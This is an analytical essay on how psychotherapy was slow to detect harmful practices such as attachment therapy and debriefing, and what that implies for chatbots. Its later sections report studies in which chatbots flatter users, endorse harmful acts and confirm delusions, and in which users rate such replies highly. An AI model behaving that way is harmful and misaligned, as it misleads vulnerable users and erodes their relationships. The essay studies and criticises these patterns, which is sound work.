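# How long psychotherapy took to detect and abandon harmful practices, and what that implies for conversational AI

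## What counts as harm from talking, and what counts as abandoning a practice

Psychotherapy, which treats psychological problems through conversation and structured exercises, helps people on average. Some forms of it have also harmed people, and in several cases practitioners kept using a harmful method for years or decades before anyone demonstrated the harm. People now tell chatbots many of the troubles they might once have taken to a therapist, and the companies that make chatbots keep changing how they respond. The history of psychotherapy is probably the closest precedent for how long a harmful way of talking to people can last and what ends it.

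*Recognition of Psychotherapy Effectiveness* (2014), a resolution that the American Psychological Association's council approved in 2012, gives a common working definition of psychotherapy. It is the "informed and intentional application of clinical methods and interpersonal stances", drawn from established psychological principles, to help people change in directions they consider desirable. The resolution also reports that, on average, people who get psychotherapy do markedly better than people who need help and go without it. That average is consistent with a minority coming out worse.

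But the definition is too narrow to cover this history. A police officer who lectures schoolchildren about drugs is not applying a clinical method, and neither is a chatbot when a user asks it whether his colleagues are plotting against him. A better term is "practice", meaning any regular way of talking to people to help them.

### Worse after treatment, and worse because of it

Rozental, Castonguay and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Negative effects in psychotherapy* that researchers have no agreed vocabulary for what goes wrong in therapy. Three terms should be kept distinct.

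An adverse event is any unwanted event during or after treatment, such as a hospital admission or a divorce, recorded before anyone decides what caused it. The trial-planning guideline *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* uses "adverse effect" for an outcome that researchers attribute to the treatment. *Adverse effects of psychotherapy* (Klatte, Strauss and colleagues, 2018) divides adverse effects into side effects, which come from treatment the therapist applied correctly, and malpractice reactions, which come from treatment applied badly.

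Therapy researchers borrowed the term "adverse event" from drug trials, where it means an untoward medical occurrence, and it fits talking treatments poorly. A teenager who runs away from home during a trial of family therapy has not had a medical event. *Recommendations on recording harms in randomised controlled trials of behaviour change interventions* (Papaioannou, Hamer-Kiwacz and colleagues, 2024) uses that example and proposes counting any event that the trial plausibly caused and that concerns the participant or another relevant person, such as a relative. It also cites a review of trial plans in which 10% left out harms on the grounds that a behavioural programme was not expected to cause any. Published reports often omit them too. Klatte and colleagues cite a count of trials for persistent depression in which one of nine psychotherapy trials gave any information on adverse events,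 compared with 39 of 42 drug trials. So when an older therapy trial mentions no harm, that is weak evidence that there was none.

Deterioration is a client's getting worse during or after treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire before and after, and then apply the Reliable Change Index:

RCI = (score after − score before) / S

Here S is the standard error of the difference, the typical size of the change that the questionnaire's own imprecision would produce in someone who had not changed. By convention an index beyond 1.96 in the bad direction counts as deterioration. (Imprecision alone would give a change that large, in one direction or the other, about one time in twenty.)

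Between 5 and 10% of adult patients in clinical trials end up worse than they began, according to an estimate in *No pain, no gain revisited*, a 2024 article on bad experiences in therapy. This figure includes patients who were already getting worse and others who lost a job or a parent during treatment, so it is not the share of people whom therapy harms. People on waiting lists get worse too. *In the Absence of Effects*, an analysis of internet-based therapy, cites earlier work on depression and anxiety in which the odds of deterioration were lower in treatment than on a waiting list.

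A client has deteriorated if their wellbeing score is lower after treatment than it was at the start. Treatment has harmed them if their score is lower than the one they would have had at the same moment without treatment, a score nobody can observe.

Suppose a client scores 40 before treatment and 55 after it, where higher scores are better. She has improved and is probably grateful. But if she would have recovered to 70 on her own, as many people do after a shock, the treatment reduced her recovery by 15 points. Another client falls from 40 to 30 during treatment but would have fallen to 15 without it, so the treatment helped him even though he deteriorated. Slower improvement has to count as harm because of cases like the first, where treatment leaves a client worse off than she would have been without it, even though every before-and-after measurement shows improvement.

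Whether she counts as harmed depends on the definition. *Doing no harm in mindfulness-based programs* (Baer, Crane and colleagues, 2019) quotes one that requires "a sustained deterioration" caused directly by the treatment, which would exclude her, and another that defines harm as outcomes worse than they would have been without treatment, which would include her. The second definition is better but much harder to apply, because nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without treatment. A randomised trial gets round this by assigning people to treatment or no treatment by chance, so that the untreated group shows, on average, what would have happened to the treated group without treatment.

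Averages can still hide harm. If treatment raises half the clients' scores by 10 points and lowers the other half's by 10, the mean difference is zero, and the harm shows up only as a wider spread of scores. For yes-or-no outcomes such as a suicide attempt, researchers can report the number needed to harm, which is 1 divided by the difference in risk. If the risk were 8% with treatment and 5% without, the number needed to harm would be 1/0.03, or about 33, meaning one extra bad outcome for about every 33 people treated.

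### Lilienfeld's criteria and his list

In *Psychological Treatments That Cause Harm* (2007), the psychologist Scott Lilienfeld turned these ideas into a test. A treatment is a potentially harmful therapy if it has demonstrably harmed clients or other people (such as relatives), the harm lasts, and independent teams have replicated the finding. Slower improvement counts as harm.

The second condition is there because some good treatments hurt at first. Perhaps 10 to 20% of patients with post-traumatic stress disorder get temporarily worse when a therapist begins exposing them to what they fear, and they then improve at the same rate as everyone else. Lilienfeld adds that promoters of bad treatments have used "worse before better" as an excuse. The third condition guards against chance findings, but repeating a finding of harm requires giving more people the treatment that seems to hurt them,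 which researchers are understandably reluctant to do.

Lilienfeld did not count wasted time as harm. An ineffective treatment can keep someone from an effective one for years, but if that delay counted as harm, every treatment except the best would be harmful.

The list has two levels. Level I, probable harm, requires repeated randomised trials, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), or rare events that consistently and suddenly appear soon after treatment begins. Level II, possible harm, requires repeated comparisons of groups that were not randomly assigned, or repeated experiments with single patients.

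| Practice | Level | Potential harm | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical incident stress debriefing (one structured session soon after a traumatic event) | I | Post-traumatic stress symptoms | Randomised trials |
| Scared Straight (prison visits to frighten teenagers out of crime) | I | Worse conduct problems | Randomised trials |
| Facilitated communication (a helper supports an autistic child's hand at a keyboard) | I | False accusations of child abuse | Rare events in case reports |
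| Attachment therapies such as rebirthing | I | Death and serious injury of children | Rare events in case reports |
| Recovered-memory techniques | I | False memories of trauma | Rare events in case reports |
| Therapy that seeks out hidden personalities in dissociative identity disorder | I | New "alter" personalities | Rare events in case reports |
| Grief counselling after normal bereavement | I | More depressive symptoms | Meta-analysis |
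| Expressive-experiential therapies (release of strong feelings) | I | Worse painful emotions | Randomised trials |
| Boot camps for conduct disorder | I | Worse conduct problems | Meta-analysis |
| DARE (police officers teach pupils to refuse drugs) | I | More use of alcohol and other substances | Randomised trials |
| Peer groups for conduct disorder | II | Worse conduct problems | Non-randomised comparisons |
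| Relaxation for panic-prone patients | II | Panic attacks | Single-patient experiments |

Four of the ten Level I entries rest on case reports, which normally rank as the weakest kind of evidence. They were accepted because a death by suffocation during a therapy session would otherwise be so rare that a few cases are considerable evidence of harm. Trials, by contrast, are good at detecting modest changes in common problems, such as arrests or anxiety.

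The list's relevance to psychotherapy proper is debatable. Klatte and colleagues cite a review which concluded that trials seldom show harm caused by treatment, and that the harmful treatments are mostly prevention programmes or other interventions that few would call psychotherapy. Scared Straight and DARE fit that description. Lilienfeld called the list provisional, and later work has weakened the case against some entries.

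### No licence before use

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must put the drug through staged trials and convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective. Psychology has no equivalent process. Governments license therapists but not the techniques they use, so a therapist can try a new technique on clients the same week they think of it. Purgato (2020), in *Regulatory requirements for psychological interventions*, found no specific standards for the type or quantity of evidence that a new psychological treatment needs before it enters everyday use.

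When Lykos asked the FDA to approve sessions combining talk therapy with the drug MDMA, the agency told its advisers that misconduct by therapists was outside its control, according to Citeline's *Lykos’ MDMA Trial Conduct Allegations Influence US FDA Advisory Committee*. Software is a partial exception to this limit. The FDA has approved Rejoyn, a prescription app for depression, although *Should Psychotherapy Be Approved and Prescribed Like a Drug?* describes it as still experimental.

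General-purpose chatbots are unlicensed, though people use them for comfort and advice. In *Technological folie à deux*, the psychiatrists and AI researchers Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) observed that the rules for medical software do not apply to these chatbots because their makers do not market them as medical products.

### Five dates

With no licensing step at the start, everything depends on what happens after a practice is already in use. Five dates make one practice comparable with another:

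1. Introduction, when practitioners first use the practice or describe it in print.
2. First published warning, when somebody argues in print that it may hurt people, however thin the evidence.
3. First controlled evidence of harm, from a study with a proper comparison. This can be a randomised trial, or a blinded test that exposes the error from which the harm follows.
4. Official rejection, when a professional body, a government agency or a clinical guideline advises against it.
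5. Measurable fall in use, when a count of clients, programmes or practitioners shows clearly less of it than before.

The time from the first date to the third is how long the harm took to detect, and the time from the third to the fifth is how long the practice continued after that. Only the fifth date marks abandonment, since a practice can continue after it is officially condemned or fade before then. The fifth date is often the hardest to establish. Lilienfeld found surprisingly few data on how many therapists used the listed practices at all.

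For chatbots, a timeline should date interaction patterns rather than products. An interaction pattern is a way of responding that recurs across many conversations, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes. Product dates would mislead because a pattern can persist in a retired model's successor, or disappear in one version and return in the next. A pattern has declined only when it appears less often in comparable conversations and stays rare through later updates.

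### How a chatbot gets its manner

Developers begin with a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and train it to predict text. At each point in a very large collection of writing, the model assigns a probability p to the word or word fragment that actually comes next. Training adjusts the parameters to minimise the average of −log p, so the model learns to assign higher probabilities to real text. The trained model can plausibly continue almost any text, but nothing in this step favours replies that are good for the reader.

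The manner comes mostly from later steps. Developers train the model further on selected examples of good conversations. People rate sample replies, and the developers adjust the parameters to make the kinds of reply that score well more likely. Some developers also use ratings from another AI model that works from written principles. They then add filters for forbidden content and a system prompt, which is a set of written instructions that the model receives with every conversation and that users normally do not see.

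The ratings can introduce problems because a rater judges a reply on the spot, without knowing how the user will be doing in six months. Dohnány and colleagues argue that raters, like everyone else, enjoy agreement, so training on their scores can produce sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

A model update is any change to the trained model or its instructions that alters how the chatbot behaves. Developers cannot determine what a model has learned by reading its parameters, and they cannot test every possible conversation, so they discover some behaviour only after release. For example, OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to ChatGPT within days because it was excessively flattering.

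A chatbot can also affect far more people than a therapist can. Dohnány and colleagues report that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in 2025, and cite estimates that 2 to 24% of people use chatbots for companionship, emotional support or personal advice. Applied to those 700 million users, these percentages would give 14 million to 168 million people. That range is crude, and those users do not all talk to the same model. But even if one version served only a tenth of the lower figure, an update to it would change the support that 1.4 million people get each week. When a therapist adopts a bad technique, it affects only that therapist's clients until other therapists adopt it too.

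### Selection pressure

Selection pressure is any process that makes some practices spread and others disappear according to a measured or felt result. It requires that practices vary, that there is a signal of how each one turns out, and that something retains the practices that do well by that signal, so that they are more common in the next round.

Therapy has always had variation, and Lilienfeld put the number of "brands" at well over 500. Training courses, manuals and therapists' working habits keep practices in use. But the signal that a practice is harmful is weak, because a therapist sees how a client is before treatment (B) and after it (T), never how she would have been without it (U). If therapy slows a client's recovery, the therapist still sees her getting better.

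With chatbots, variation is easy, since a company can produce a new version by rewriting a paragraph of instructions. Retention is close to perfect, because every user of a version gets the same parameters. Signals arrive in huge numbers, but most of them record only whether a user liked a reply or came back the next day. Selection on chatbot behaviour is therefore probably much stronger than it ever was on therapies, and it may favour a harmful pattern as readily as remove one. The question is whether the people who decide what the next version keeps receive any signal of lasting harm while the pattern is still in use.

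## Satisfaction reports: why clients, therapists and chatbot users miss harm

Asking people whether a treatment helped them is the simplest way to evaluate it, but it can miss harm. A client who knows she got better can still be wrong about why, and so can her therapist, which is how people come to praise treatments that harmed them. For example, most people who went through debriefing liked it, yet it is first on Lilienfeld's list of harmful practices.

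As before, B is a client's wellbeing before treatment, T her wellbeing after it, and U what it would have been by then without it. So

T − B = (T − U) + (U − B)

The left side, T − B, is the change that the client and the therapist both see. T − U is the effect of the treatment, and U − B is the change that would have happened anyway. The earlier client gained 15 points but would have gained 30 on her own, so T − U is −15 and U − B is +30. At best, a satisfaction report tracks T − B.

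### Improvement that the treatment did not cause

People tend to seek help when they feel worst. Grief and the shock of an accident usually ease over the following months, so a therapist who starts treatment then will see most clients recover almost regardless of what she does.

Regression to the mean has a similar effect even when the underlying problem never goes away. Wellbeing fluctuates, and people sign up for therapy in bad weeks, which ordinary weeks tend to follow. If the average and spread of scores stay the same over time, the expected later score is

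mean + r × (first score − mean)

where r is the correlation between scores on the two occasions. Suppose the mean is 60, r is 0.6 and a client arrives with a score of 40. Her expected score next time is 60 − 0.6 × 20 = 48, a gain of 8 points with no treatment at all.

Other gains come from the therapy but not from its technique. An hour of a kind person's full attention helps many people, and so does expecting to get better. These benefits can hide a harmful technique. If attention adds 10 points and the technique takes away 6, the client ends up 4 points better off and thanks the therapist, though she would have done better with someone who only listened. Sometimes nothing has changed, but a client who has spent months and a lot of money on therapy has a motive to believe it worked, and she may remember herself as worse off at the start than she was.

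Suppose 100 people have just been through a traumatic event, and 75 of them would recover without help. All 100 attend a session that stops 10 of those 75 from recovering. (The 75 is a round number, and the 10 is invented for illustration.) The practitioner sees 65 people recover and 35 stay unwell. She cannot tell the 10 people she harmed from the 25 who would have stayed unwell anyway.

Whether she thinks the session helped depends on her estimate of U. Therapists seldom meet people who recover without therapy, so they are likely to overestimate how badly untreated people fare. If she thinks only 40 of the 100 would have recovered on their own, she will credit the session with 25 recoveries when in fact it prevented 10.

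Asking clients whether they were satisfied would not help the therapist much. Suppose that 75% of clients recover after a useless but harmless session, and 65% after a harmful one. Suppose also that 80% of those who recover say they were satisfied, as do 50% of those who don't, because they liked the therapist. Then 72.5% of clients would report satisfaction after the harmless session and 69.5% after the harmful one. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need roughly 3,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference in satisfaction, but only about 330 to detect the difference in recovery.

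### Those who leave and those who get the blame

Clients who are getting worse may stop coming, and so miss a survey given at the end of treatment. Suppose a treatment makes 10 of a clinic's 100 clients worse, and 8 of those 10 leave early, along with 12 of the others. The survey will then cover 80 clients, of whom 2 (2.5%) were harmed, when the true rate is 10%.

Lilienfeld points out that a high drop-out rate does not prove harm, since some clients leave because they have recovered quickly or moved to another state. He recommends that researchers analyse everyone they assigned to a treatment, including those who left. Researchers must then fill in the missing scores, either by carrying forward each person's last recorded score or by counting everyone who left as a failure, but each method depends on a guess about why people left.

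When a client stays in treatment and gets worse, the therapist can attribute the decline to the client's resistance or to a disorder more serious than it first looked. Sometimes that is true. But if the therapist always explains decline this way and credits the treatment with every improvement, no outcome can count against the treatment. Clients can blame themselves in the same way, particularly if they have watched others in the same programme apparently thrive.

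### The encounter-group casualties

One early study tested whether the people who run a treatment notice the harm it does. It examined encounter groups, which were fashionable in the United States in the 1960s and early 1970s. According to Yalom (1995), in *Theory & Practice*, eight to twenty people met for a limited time, often just hours or days, set aside ordinary politeness, confronted one another and expressed strong feelings. The organisers generally described the experience as "growth" rather than therapy, and did not call the members patients.

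The psychiatrist Irvin Yalom and the psychologist Morton Lieberman published their study of the casualties in 1971. They attached the groups to a three-credit Stanford course on race and prejudice. Kurzweil (1973), a critic of the study, put the enrolment at about 180. Sixteen well-trained leaders from rival schools, such as Gestalt therapy and psychodrama, ran groups in their own styles, and a recording guided the leaderless groups. Other students, selected at random, served as controls.

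Yalom and Lieberman counted a student as a casualty if the group had done them lasting psychological damage. They found 16 casualties, about 9% of the students who completed the groups. Lilienfeld cites the study and points out that the members noticed deterioration that the leaders did not. The leaders may have missed it because they believed that tears and confrontation were how the method worked, and so had little reason to see them as signs of injury.

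Kurzweil objected that students earning course credit were unlike ordinary participants, some of whom joined encounter groups to look for sex or a spouse. This is a good reason not to apply the 9% to commercial groups, where the rate could have been higher or lower. The figure also depends on the researchers' case-by-case judgement that the group had caused the damage. But Kurzweil's objection does little to explain why the leaders missed the harm. They were experienced and knew that researchers were studying their groups, yet they overlooked people whom other members could see were in trouble.

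Yalom attributes the decline of encounter groups to fads and fashions, not to this finding. He had made extravagant predictions about their future in earlier editions of his textbook, but by 1995 he could find hardly any. The techniques survived under other names, so anyone who counted only groups called "encounter groups" would have wrongly concluded that the practice was over. By then Lifespring, a company that sold self-improvement courses, had put more than 92,000 people through small groups that in his view differed little from the old ones.

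### Flattery and the unwritten apology

A person who describes a quarrel to a chatbot gives only one side of it and probably hopes for agreement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often chatbots give that agreement and how it affects people.

The researchers first gave 11,587 prompts to 11 language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. Another model judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of prompts used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where strangers decide who is in the wrong. The forum had condemned the writer of every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful acts, such as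 pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

The Decoder, a technology news site, chose a mild example. Someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins, and asked whether that was all right. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

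In the experiments, researchers randomly assigned 2,405 participants in the United States, with an average age of 38, to a chatbot reply that endorsed the user's behaviour or one that disapproved of it. Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how much they felt in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table gives the average rating for the endorsing reply minus the average for the disapproving one.

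| Participants | Task | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 804 | Imagine a conflict and read a reply in a warm or a machine-like style | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| 801 | Imagine a conflict and read a reply supposedly from a person or from an AI | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| 800 | Discuss a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot, over eight turns | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

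Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of writers apologised or admitted fault after the disapproving reply, compared with 50% after the flattering one, possibly because the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or discuss that person's point of view.

People nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Many called it "objective" or "fair". Participants who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who believed a person had, but it swayed their judgement just as much. Labelling replies as AI-written is therefore unlikely to offer much protection.

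This is good evidence that people can prefer the reply that leaves them less willing to make peace. It is harder to say whether that reply harmed them, because the experiments had no group that received a neutral reply or no reply at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often took attempts at neutral replies as agreement. In the notation above, the experiments compared two values of T without measuring U, so part of the difference could come from the disapproving chatbot making people more conciliatory than they would have been alone.

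Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say in a preprint of the same paper that they deliberately asked for ambiguous and fairly low-stakes conflicts in the live experiment, so some participants who came away feeling more in the right may well have been right. All three experiments measured people's intentions straight after the exchange, so they cannot show how many friendships suffered.

### Thumbs up for distorted conversations

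In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations that people had with the chatbot Claude in one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for "disempowerment", which they define as a conversation leaving someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or having acted against their own values.

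To protect privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. A small model first removed irrelevant ones, such as pure coding help. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three risks. The first is that the user's picture of reality becomes distorted, and a conversation counts as severe if, for example, Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot. The second is that the user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot, and the third is that the user lets it make personal decisions and write personal messages.

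According to Anthropic's own summary of the study, a severe risk of distorting reality appeared in about 1 conversation in 1,300, a severe risk of users handing over moral judgement in 1 in 2,100, and a severe risk of users handing over decisions in 1 in 6,000. Mild forms were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each risk. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with a severe risk of distorting reality.

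Claude distorted reality far more often by agreeing too readily with what the user already believed than by inventing facts, which was rare. Most commonly, the belief was about what another person was thinking or feeling. In most of these groups of conversations, the distortion grew over the exchange because the user sought confirmation, got it and built on it. Users who had become attached to the chatbot most often gave it the role of a substitute therapist.

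The researchers applied the same classification to more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three risks, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Such conversations also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed or whether different people were rating conversations.

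They then picked out conversations in which the risk seemed to have become real. Some users had sent a message that Claude wrote and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These conversations got fewer thumbs up than average, but the researchers had used regret as one of the signs to identify them. Low ratings were therefore almost guaranteed, and they are little evidence that people correct their opinion once they see the consequences. Users who had adopted a false belief and seemed to have acted on it still rated their conversations above average; from their point of view, Claude had helped them see the truth.

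These numbers are rough because the people who press a thumb button are a small and probably unusual group, and each thumb applies to a whole conversation. We also don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The model's ratings reportedly fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is an easy test on a four-level scale. A rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every correct answer except "severe". The exact rates are therefore less certain than the broader finding that users, on the whole, did not mark these conversations down.

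### When to believe a satisfied user

Most of the reasons clients misjudge therapy also apply to chatbots. Someone who types out their troubles at two in the morning will probably feel better by the next afternoon, whatever the chatbot replied. People who regret following a chatbot's advice may never reopen the conversation to say so, which is one reason Sharma and colleagues think their counts of realised harm are too low.

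Anthropic's summary describes the problem as people "voluntarily ceding" their judgement while Claude obliges, which is a version of blaming the client. Users in the study did usually ask for the verdicts and scripts they got. But clients also ask therapists for unwise things, and a therapist who agrees is still responsible for the result.

Chatbot users are worse placed than therapy clients in two respects. A conversation with a chatbot normally has no witness, whereas the students in the encounter groups had other members who could see that they were struggling. The harm may also fall on someone who never gets to rate the conversation, such as the friend who was owed an apology.

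Satisfaction is still a fair guide when U is close to B, that is, when little would have changed without help. A man who has avoided lifts for twenty years and now uses them every day can reliably judge his treatment. So can a programmer whose code runs after a chatbot corrects it. Where people would otherwise have declined, satisfaction can understate the benefit, since a treatment that merely keeps someone stable may disappoint them.

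Satisfaction is also direct evidence of benefit when the experience itself is what people wanted. Yalom cites a 1991 survey of Americans in small groups, from Bible classes to self-help meetings, in which 82% rated feeling less alone as highly important. If a lonely person says that a group or a chatbot made the evening easier, there is little reason to doubt it, although it doesn't show how lonely they will be in a year. Complaints are useful too, because clients usually know when they have felt humiliated or coerced.

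Praise is least informative when it comes soon after a crisis, because most people would have improved anyway, or when the harm appears only later. It can be misleading if the treatment has changed the beliefs the person uses to judge it. A user who has come to believe, with a chatbot's encouragement, that his family is spying on him will give the chatbot a good rating, and may do so again six months later. If anyone notices the harm, it will probably be a relative or a doctor.

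## Case reports: deaths in attachment therapy and delusions among chatbot users

A relative or doctor who sees someone come to harm can write a case report, an account of what happened to one person. The report gives the outcome after treatment (T), but readers usually have to guess what the outcome would have been without treatment (U), though the guess is occasionally easy.

### When a few cases are enough

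How much weight the rare events on Lilienfeld's list deserve, without a trial, depends on how many of them would happen by coincidence. If N people get the treatment, the event befalls similar untreated people at a rate of λ per person per year, and observers count only events within t years of the treatment, then

expected coincidences = N × λ × t

When this number is far below 1, chance is a poor explanation for even a single case.

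In April 2000 a ten-year-old girl, Candace Newmaker, suffocated in a sheet while adults pushed against her during a 70-minute therapy session in Colorado. Even if nobody knew the cause, one death would be strong evidence against the treatment, because a child is very unlikely to die by coincidence during a session. Seventy minutes is about 1/7,500 of a year. If one child in 1,000 died each year, which is well above the real American rate, 10,000 such sessions would produce about 10,000 × 0.001 × 1/7,500 = 0.0013 deaths by coincidence.

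Most cases are less clear than this, because people don't start treatment at random moments, and whatever sends them to a therapist may also cause the event. Lilienfeld's examples of rare events include a first panic attack, but someone who has just sought help for anxiety is much more likely than most people to have one that month. λ should be the rate among people who have just sought help for similar problems, which usually nobody has measured.

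The timing of a symptom also can't show whether treatment caused it or only revealed it. Lilienfeld cites a finding that about 20% of patients with dissociative identity disorder (formerly multiple personality disorder) have clear "alter" personalities before therapy, and that in the rest the alters emerge only afterwards. Therapists who specialise in the disorder reply that they are discovering alters that were already there. To answer them, Lilienfeld had to use other evidence, such as the fact that a small number of therapists make most of the diagnoses.

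Case reports are also useless for detecting harms that don't stand out, because doctors don't write up a patient who took eight months to recover instead of five.

### Attachment therapy before 2000

Attachment therapists treated adopted and fostered children who were defiant or cold towards their new parents. Chaffin, Hanson and colleagues (2006), in *Report of the APSAC Task Force on Attachment Therapy, Reactive Attachment Disorder*, describe the theory behind the more coercive methods. Children who have suffered neglect or separation supposedly carry a suppressed rage that prevents them from loving anyone, so an adult has to provoke the rage, release it and show the child who is in control. (Mainstream attachment theory, from which the therapy took its name, recommends more or less the opposite: calm, sensitive and predictable care.)

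In attachment therapy, adults held the child down, sometimes for three to five hours, and forced eye contact. Several adults could lie on top of the child at once. Some therapists also told parents to control all the child's food, water and toilet use at home. In "rebirthing", the variant that killed Candace, the child had to fight her way out of a wrapping that represented the womb.

The psychologist Robert Zaslow developed the holding method in the 1960s and 1970s, at first for autistic children. He surrendered his California licence in 1971 after a patient was injured in a session. The psychiatrist Foster Cline then brought similar techniques to a clinic in Evergreen, Colorado, and used them on adopted children. Cline later gave up his licence too, after an investigation of another incident. The method still spread in the 1980s and 1990s as American families adopted more older children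 from orphanages abroad.

Deaths of children linked to attachment therapy began in the 1990s. In 1997 Krystal Tibbets, who was three, died after her adoptive father lay on top of her and pressed his fist into her abdomen. He claimed that a therapy centre had taught him to do this, which the therapist denied. Chaffin and colleagues report that critics attributed six or more deaths to the therapy or its associated parenting methods, though the exact number is uncertain. Lilienfeld wrote that several children had suffocated during rebirthing sessions. This seems too strong, because the deaths had various causes, including forced drinking of water, and several happened at home.

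This variety made the deaths easier to explain away. Proponents replied that parents had misapplied the techniques, or that abusive parents were blaming a therapist to excuse themselves. That reply was sometimes plausible when a child died at home, since a parent violent enough to kill a child might have done so without any therapy.

### The tape and the trial

Candace's adoptive mother had taken her from North Carolina to Evergreen for a two-week, $7,000 course. The therapist in charge, Connell Watkins, had been clinical director of the centre that grew out of Cline's clinic. Watkins and a colleague, Julie Ponder, routinely videotaped their sessions, and prosecutors called the tape their key evidence, according to The Seattle Times' *'Rebirthing session' ends in death; therapists charged* (2001).

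The tape showed Candace screaming that she couldn't breathe. CNN (2001) reported that Watkins's lawyer repeatedly paused the tape at the trial to ask Watkins whether she had any reason at that point to believe the girl was in physical danger, and each time she said no. Her answer fits the theory she worked from, under which therapists in effect learned to ignore distress that should have made them stop. Chaffin and colleagues explain that rebirthers took a child's distress as resistance, to be overcome with more force.

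The jury convicted both women of reckless child abuse resulting in death. Each received the minimum sentence of 16 years in prison but could have received 48 (Kohler, 2001, *Therapists sentenced to 16 years in rebirthing death*).

Colorado's governor, Bill Owens, signed a ban on rebirthing on 17 April 2001, midway through the trial and two days before the first anniversary of Candace's death. His spokesman knew of no similar law in any other state, according to Janofsky (2001), in *Girl's Death Brings Ban on Kind of Therapy*. The ban remains in *C.R.S. Section 12-245-224* of the Colorado Revised Statutes, which forbids licensed, registered or certified therapists to use or recommend rebirthing or anything similar. It defines rebirthing as a re-enactment of birth that involves restraint dangerous enough to injure or kill, and a parent cannot consent to such restraint on a child's behalf. The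 rule is narrow, since Watkins and Ponder had no licences and the definition doesn't cover holding a child down for hours without re-enacting a birth.

### The task force, and what survived

Professional bodies went further than the legislature. The *Policy Statement on Coercive Interventions for Attachment Disorders* from the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry (AACAP) covered both rebirthing and "compression holding". In 2006 the task force of the American Professional Society on the Abuse of Children (APSAC), led by Chaffin, advised against many techniques, including enforced holding, provoked rage, humiliation and control of food or water. It also told child welfare agencies to treat such practices as suspected abuse, even when parents described them as therapy.

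The task force had no randomised trial of the therapy to draw on. The most widely cited study of holding therapy compared 12 treated children with 11 others, and the families had chosen their own groups. The case against the therapy therefore rested on the deaths, the lack of proven benefit and some indirect evidence, such as experiments in which people who vented anger physically became angrier.

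Proponents objected that most critics had never watched the therapy, as Chaffin and colleagues conceded. Proponents also maintained that holding was safe when therapists did it properly. The critics reasonably answered that a treatment is too dangerous if imperfect use can kill a child, especially when nobody has shown that it works. The best-known death also occurred during treatment by people who trained other attachment therapists, so inexperience was a weak excuse.

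Some proponents changed their minds. ATTACh, an association that Cline and his colleagues had founded, endorsed the task force's list in a white paper adopted in 2007. In the paper, ATTACh also complained, reasonably, that none of the official statements explained how to tell a coercive technique from an acceptable one.

But Chaffin and colleagues found that the practice continued among networks of therapists, caseworkers and adoptive parents, under labels that changed frequently. Later accounts described coercive holding of children in public care in north-west England. In 2023, a two-year-old American boy died after his adoptive parents bound him, apparently drawing on attachment-parenting advice. Nobody has counted how many therapists or parents use these methods, so any fall in their use can't be dated.

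Candace's death led within a year to changes that two lost licences and several earlier deaths had not brought about. The tape was probably decisive because it left so little to dispute. It showed what the therapists did, how she responded and how the session ended.

### What 185 reports about chatbots contain

Chatbot conversations also leave a record, the transcript. But the injuries people attribute to chatbots are mostly psychological, and a transcript can't show how a user's mental health would have changed without the chatbot.

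The largest published collection of cases comes from King's College London. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan et al., 2026) analysed reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group, through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. The researchers removed duplicates and responses with too little detail, which left 185 of the original 237. Of these, 95 came from people describing their own experience and 90 from relatives, partners and others.

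Two raters with clinical experience coded each report, and a third settled disagreements. They judged that 102 of the reports (55%) described delusions, false beliefs held firmly despite the evidence. In 58 of the 102 the beliefs were grandiose, such as having a special mission, and in 35 they were persecutory. The chatbot had endorsed the beliefs in 50.

Many of the consequences were serious. Over half of the 185 reports mentioned social isolation, a third the breakdown of a relationship and a sixth the loss of a job. Four described a suicide, and only eight mentioned recovery. Families have taken some chatbot-related deaths to court.

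It is hard to tell from a short account whether somebody was deluded. Before the third rater's review, the two raters disagreed on about 29% of reports. Their kappa, which runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.52, which the researchers call moderate. The raters also saw only the reports, not the conversations, so "the chatbot endorsed it" means that the person filling in the form described it that way.

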